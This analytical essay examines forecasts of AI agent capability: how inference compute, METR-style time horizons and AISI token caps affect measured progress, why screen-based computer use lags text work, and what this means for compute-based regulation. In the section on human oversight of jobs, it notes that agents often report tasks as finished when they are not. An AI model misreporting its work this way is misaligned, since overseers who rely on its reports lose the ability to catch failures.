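Muse Spark 1.3 is the best example of more effort failing to raise a score. On OSWorld 2.0, it scored 34.0%, 33.7%, 32.3%, 31.5% and 32.2% at five settings from minimal to xhigh, even though at xhigh it wrote 53,000 tokens per task instead of 16,000 and made 94 calls instead of 66. It had plenty of room to improve, and more effort had raised its score by 16 points on OSWorld, where tasks are shorter. On OSWorld 2.0, the extra effort only raised the cost, by 64%. Gemini 3.8 Flash levelled off at 60%, 17 points below Astra's best score. High effort cost $2.10 more per task than medium but left its score almost unchanged.

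## What this means for forecasts of agent capability

Muse Spark 1.3's flat scores on OSWorld 2.0 are poor evidence about how its successor will do. Let S(G, C) be the score of model generation G with inference compute C. Doubling the compute of one model changes the score by

S(G, 2C) − S(G, C)

and moving to the next generation at the same compute changes it by

S(G + 1, C) − S(G, C)

Raising a model's effort setting can add almost nothing to its score even when newer models score much higher. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's scores with the adapter differed by at most 3.2 points across all six effort settings, while the best score without the adapter rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September. The navigation tests showed the same pattern, and their scores were not limited by a ceiling. Maximum effort added 0.3 points to Claude Opus 4.8's score, while moving to Opus 5.5 added 26.6 points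 at default effort.

Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, a leaderboard for OSWorld 2.0, shows another flat curve for a single model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully completed five of 108 tasks (4.6%) at both medium and maximum effort, although the estimated cost rose from $410 to $800. Its partial credit rose from 14.2% to 20%, but a forecaster who looked only at full completions would conclude that the extra compute had no effect.

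The two gains also interact, because newer models tend to benefit more from large budgets, as they did in AISI's tests. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) analyzed published benchmark scores and found that newer models generally keep improving up to larger token budgets, but that the gain per extra token showed no consistent trend.

Data on pretraining, the first stage of training, point to the same interaction. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that, across 13 OpenAI models, the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Broad measures of capability show no matching jump. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet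 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. This would allow benchmark scores to rise while the loss hardly changes, or the loss to fall while scores hardly change.

### Time horizons

Many forecasts rely on METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths. If t is the human time for a task and h is the horizon, the chance of success is

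P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β = 0.6, roughly the average on METR's own tasks, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. The 80% horizon is about 1/5 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of it.

The last of these figures depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If a long task consists of many steps that must all succeed, the chance of success should fall exponentially with length, as the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out. That gives P(t) = 0.5^(t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. On that curve, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon instead of a fifth.

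METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, so they are closer to a new employee's times than to those of someone who knows the project. A model with a given horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

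Time horizons are becoming harder to measure because METR has few very long tasks, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current set. The growth rate of the horizons is better established than their length. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in human completion times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

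### How a token cap changes the horizon

AISI measures 80% time horizons on cyber tasks and normally stops each run after 2.5 million tokens. When it raised the cap to 50 million without changing the models, the horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14, and that of one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

Ord has also argued that a horizon ten times as long takes more than ten times the tokens, and AISI's figures agree. The best models' horizon became 7 times as long with 20 times the tokens. If the horizon grows as a power of the budget, the exponent is

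ln 7 / ln 20 ≈ 0.65

and a tenfold horizon takes 10^(1/0.65), or about 35 times the tokens. The model that went from 40 minutes to 4 hours would need about 47 times.

These figures seem to conflict with AISI's finding that the tokens needed for a task grow no faster than the time a human takes, but that finding is based on whichever model's successful run used the fewest tokens on each task. An 80% horizon depends on one model succeeding reliably, which requires enough tokens for the runs that go badly as well.

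The cap also changes the measured rate of progress. Suppose an older model has a horizon of 30 minutes with a small token budget and 1 hour with a large one. A model released six months later has horizons of 2 hours and 14 hours with the same budgets. The horizon then doubles every three months with the small budget and every 1.6 months with the large one, because the newer model gains more from the extra tokens.

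AISI found this effect in its own data. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger cap and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

Both trends are faster than AISI's earlier estimates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports doubling times of 8 months as of November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026, both with the small cap. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. AISI kept the cap because without it, models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. When AISI published those estimates, its longest task took a person 12 hours, and only six tasks took 8 hours or more. The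 14-hour horizon is therefore probably an extrapolation, and the steeper trend that depends on it is less certain than the direction of the effect.

### Horizons for visual computer use

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. The level and the trend of the time horizon give very different impressions of how well agents control a screen.

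| Field | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | estimated by another method | about 20 months |

A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, closing it takes 21 to 27 months, which matches METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. If both fields keep improving at the same rate, computer use will reach each level about two years after software does.

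The level of the horizon is uncertain. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it assumed that β was 0.6 instead of measuring it. METR also cites a finding by OSWorld's developers that inaccurate clicks caused 75% of the failures they examined. But the horizon was about as short on WebArena, where agents could read the page's code, so inaccurate clicks can't fully explain the short horizon.

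METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers work relevant to AI research. It adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse when success required judgment. In one task they designed new tests for AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

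For screen control, METR's formula and newer OSWorld scores give a rough update. If an agent succeeds on a share s of tasks that typically take time t, its horizon is

h = t · 2^(ln(s/(1 − s))/β)

Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* puts the median human time on OSWorld tasks at about 112 seconds. METR divides human times by the human success rate, 72.36%, which raises the figure to about 155 seconds. The best score rose from 24.5% around the start of 2025 to 72.6% at the end, so the time horizon rose from about 42 seconds to 8 minutes, doubling every 3.4 months. The highest score that Aggarwal and colleagues list, 86.1%, corresponds to a time horizon of 21 minutes.

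Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a software horizon of about five hours, nearly 40 times the 8-minute estimate. The gap therefore stayed near the lower end of METR's range while both horizons grew.

This calculation assumes all tasks are equally long, and METR warns that the method can be far off when the horizon is much longer or shorter than the tasks. The June results on OSWorld 2.0 suggest a lower figure. If its tasks of under 45 minutes average 30 minutes, the best models' success rate of about 22% on them gives a horizon of about 7 minutes.

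### A job that is part text and part screen

Many jobs need both kinds of work. Take an invented job that takes a person 100 minutes, of which 70 are writing, analysis and code and 30 are operating a program that has no other interface. The agent has to get both parts right. Assume a text horizon of 12 hours, a screen horizon of 20 minutes, a slope of 0.6 for both, and independent errors. Then

P(text) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6 · log₂(720/70))) ≈ 0.88

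P(screen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6 · log₂(20/30))) ≈ 0.41

and the agent completes the job 0.88 × 0.41 ≈ 36% of the time. Even flawless text work would raise that only to 41%. Doubling the text horizon adds about 2 points, and doubling the screen horizon adds 13.

The table shows the success rate if the text horizon doubles every four months and the screen horizon does one of three things.

| Months from now | Screen horizon stays the same | Doubles every 20 months | Doubles every 4 months |
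|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 4 | 39% | 41% | 52% |
| 8 | 40% | 45% | 67% |
| 12 | 40% | 49% | 79% |

After a year, the forecast differs by 39 points depending on the assumption about screen control, even though screens account for only 30% of the job. A forecast based on the text horizon alone would be 98% for the text part and would not show that difference.

The result is different if a person can take over. If the agent does all the text work reliably and the person does the screen work, the person spends 30 minutes per job instead of 100 and gets through 3.3 times as many jobs. If the agent also completes half of the screen work and the person redoes the rest, the person's average time per job falls to 15 minutes, or 6.7 times as many jobs. If the agent completes 80% of the screen work, the average falls to 6 minutes, or nearly 17 times as many jobs.

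Someone also has to find the failures, since agents often report that a task is finished when it isn't. If checking takes five minutes per job, the last figure drops from nearly 17 to about 9. A lagging skill can therefore prevent full automation for a long time, even while the amount of human work shrinks quickly.

### The case for a long delay

People who expect perception and control to delay automation can point to METR's own caveat that it can't tell whether fields with short horizons will catch up or stagnate, because OSWorld is nearly the only such field in its comparison. Self-driving, which requires perception and control in real time, has improved much more slowly than the other fields in the comparison.

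High scores on simple tasks may also be a poor guide to how well agents do real work. According to Epoch AI, a nearly perfect OSWorld score means that an agent can do simple tasks in common open-source programs, such as adding page numbers to a document. In mid-2026, agents that did well on such tasks still failed most OSWorld 2.0 tasks.

The gap is wider for tasks that require high reliability. A horizon at 50% success is of little use for payments or moving machinery. With the slope above, a screen horizon of 20 minutes at 50% would be 4 minutes at 80% and 6 seconds at 99%. Nobody has measured the 99% figure, and it depends on the assumed curve, but an agent needs a much longer horizon for a task that allows no mistakes than for one that a person can check.

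Data from AI companies add to these doubts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for the best models on September 1 was 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate was about 12 minutes and Google's was about 9, so the extrapolated horizon was 133 and 177 times as long. The ratios fell to 33 and 41 when Naam compared the same models.

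Naam's comparison is evidence about messy work in general, because it covers research work, most of which doesn't require reading a screen. The comparison also depends on how one converts an index of many benchmarks into a time horizon. Naam discusses that objection and the possibility that some of the internal tasks were impossible.

### The case for a short delay

Those who expect the limit to disappear can still expect rapid automation despite the short horizon for computer use, because that horizon has been doubling about as fast as the one for software. A two-year lag is short compared with the time most organizations take to replace their systems. This view is also compatible with the within-model curves. A model that gains nothing from more reasoning may just be bad at reading screens, and the next model may be better at it, as the rapid rise in ScreenSpot-Pro scores suggests.

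Besides improving an agent's vision, developers can remove the screen from the task. Suppose a code interface replaces half of the screen work in the invented job, leaving 85 minutes of text work and 15 of screen work. The agent's success rate would immediately rise from 36% to 49%, almost as much as if its screen horizon had doubled. The Minecraft agents avoided the screen altogether. Harnesses can similarly help without any change to the model, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

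AI research may also speed up before agents are good at operating screens, because it is mostly reading, programming and running experiments. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic now makes AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the speedup. Unless developers deliberately slow down, Lifland and colleagues expect AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers. If that happened, research on perception and control would speed up too, though experiments with physical robots would still take time.

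Recent progress favors a short delay for office work on a computer that waits for the agent, because agents can do much of the work in code and people can check the rest. The evidence for a longer delay is much stronger for driving, machinery and live operations, where developers often can't provide a code interface that lets the agent avoid perception or take its time.

### Forecasts scored in 2026

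Forecasters have so far underestimated agents that use computers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates a survey in which 421 people predicted what the best benchmark scores would be at the end of 2025. Most respondents were early in their careers and expected rapid progress.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
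| Cybench | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |

The OSWorld outcome also shows how extra compute can affect a scored forecast. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, the score Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reached by choosing among ten runs of two models. The revision raises the rough horizon estimate from 5.6 minutes to 8. A forecast of what "AI" will score should specify how many attempts are allowed.

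*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI very quickly taking over AI research. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that an agent that chose the best of ten runs passed the scenario's August 2025 projection for OSWorld on October 3. On software, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* finds that the 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the project's model. It grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph that the project originally published, which contained an error.

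In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a software horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already looked too low, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the central figure alone would be a weak basis for a new forecast.

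*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, scores ten other January predictions as of August 13. In each of five subjects, Cotra had given an easier task an 80% chance and a harder one a 20% chance. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of the predictions. Progress in games was somewhat ahead. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after months of play and about 112,000 steps, and Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. Event planning was only on track. Cotra found no documented case of an agent organizing a child's birthday party from start to finish, and considered a 100-guest wedding clearly out of reach.

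Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but noted that such milestones favor AI because they have to be easy to specify. The results partly support both sides of the argument, since perception did not keep agents from finishing a long video game, but dealing with vendors, guests and deadlines still seemed to require reliability and judgment they lacked.

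### One score at one budget

A regulator that relies on a score from a single token budget can underestimate a model. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, AISI's long cyber exercise, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so all of them would have appeared incapable in a test capped at 10 million. Tokens also keep getting cheaper, so an ordinary criminal may later be able to afford a budget that only a government can afford today.

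The same regulator can overestimate a model if the test is too generous. The test may count a task as solved when any of hundreds of submissions is correct, use a harness that ordinary users don't have, or pause the clock while the model thinks, even though the model would have to work in real time. A high score on text-based tasks can also lead the regulator to overestimate how well the model would do a job that involves a screen.

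AISI proposes reporting performance as a curve over several compute budgets instead of a single number, and showing separately how hard the solvable tasks are and how reliably the model solves them. It is also trying to define a minimum informative budget, the point at which more compute no longer lets the model solve harder tasks. For agents that see and act, such a report would also need to specify the harness, the timing rules and the number of attempts.

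### Thresholds on training compute

Some proposals for regulating AI limit training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Ruiloba Portilla examines one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. The proposal would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. It would also prohibit further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP.

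Ord describes two ways in which inference compute could weaken such limits. A developer could stay under the threshold and run the finished model with much more compute. Or it could use that compute to produce high-quality training data, train a better model of the same size on the data, and repeat.

Ruiloba Portilla compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate of 10 to 100 times. Smaller models also use less compute per token, so the ratio in compute is probably lower than the ratio in tokens.

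If making up for each factor of 10 in training takes 14 to 25 times as much inference, making up for a factor of 1,000 would take roughly 3,000 to 16,000 times as much. In practice, scores level off well before that, so Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds remain useful but should allow for some gain from inference.

The exchange rate between inference and training compute also varies by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller model gained more on a customer service one. These tests are all text-based. Where an agent's score stays flat with more inference because it misreads the screen, extra inference can't replace training at all, and a threshold would work better than an exchange rate. A harness that improves the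 agent's memory could still raise its score without any additional training compute.

The second route is harder to judge. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running one broad set of benchmarks at a given score falls by a median factor of 73 a year, though other ways of averaging give factors from 27 to 32,000. Cheaper inference lowers the cost of producing training data, but public figures don't show whether developers are repeating the cycle.

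OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies also agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds for Anthropic that loss is a useful measure but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to Techkoll, Kaplan adds that reinforcement learning has greatly increased capability while barely changing loss. A limit on loss alone could therefore miss a model that had become much better at using a large inference budget.
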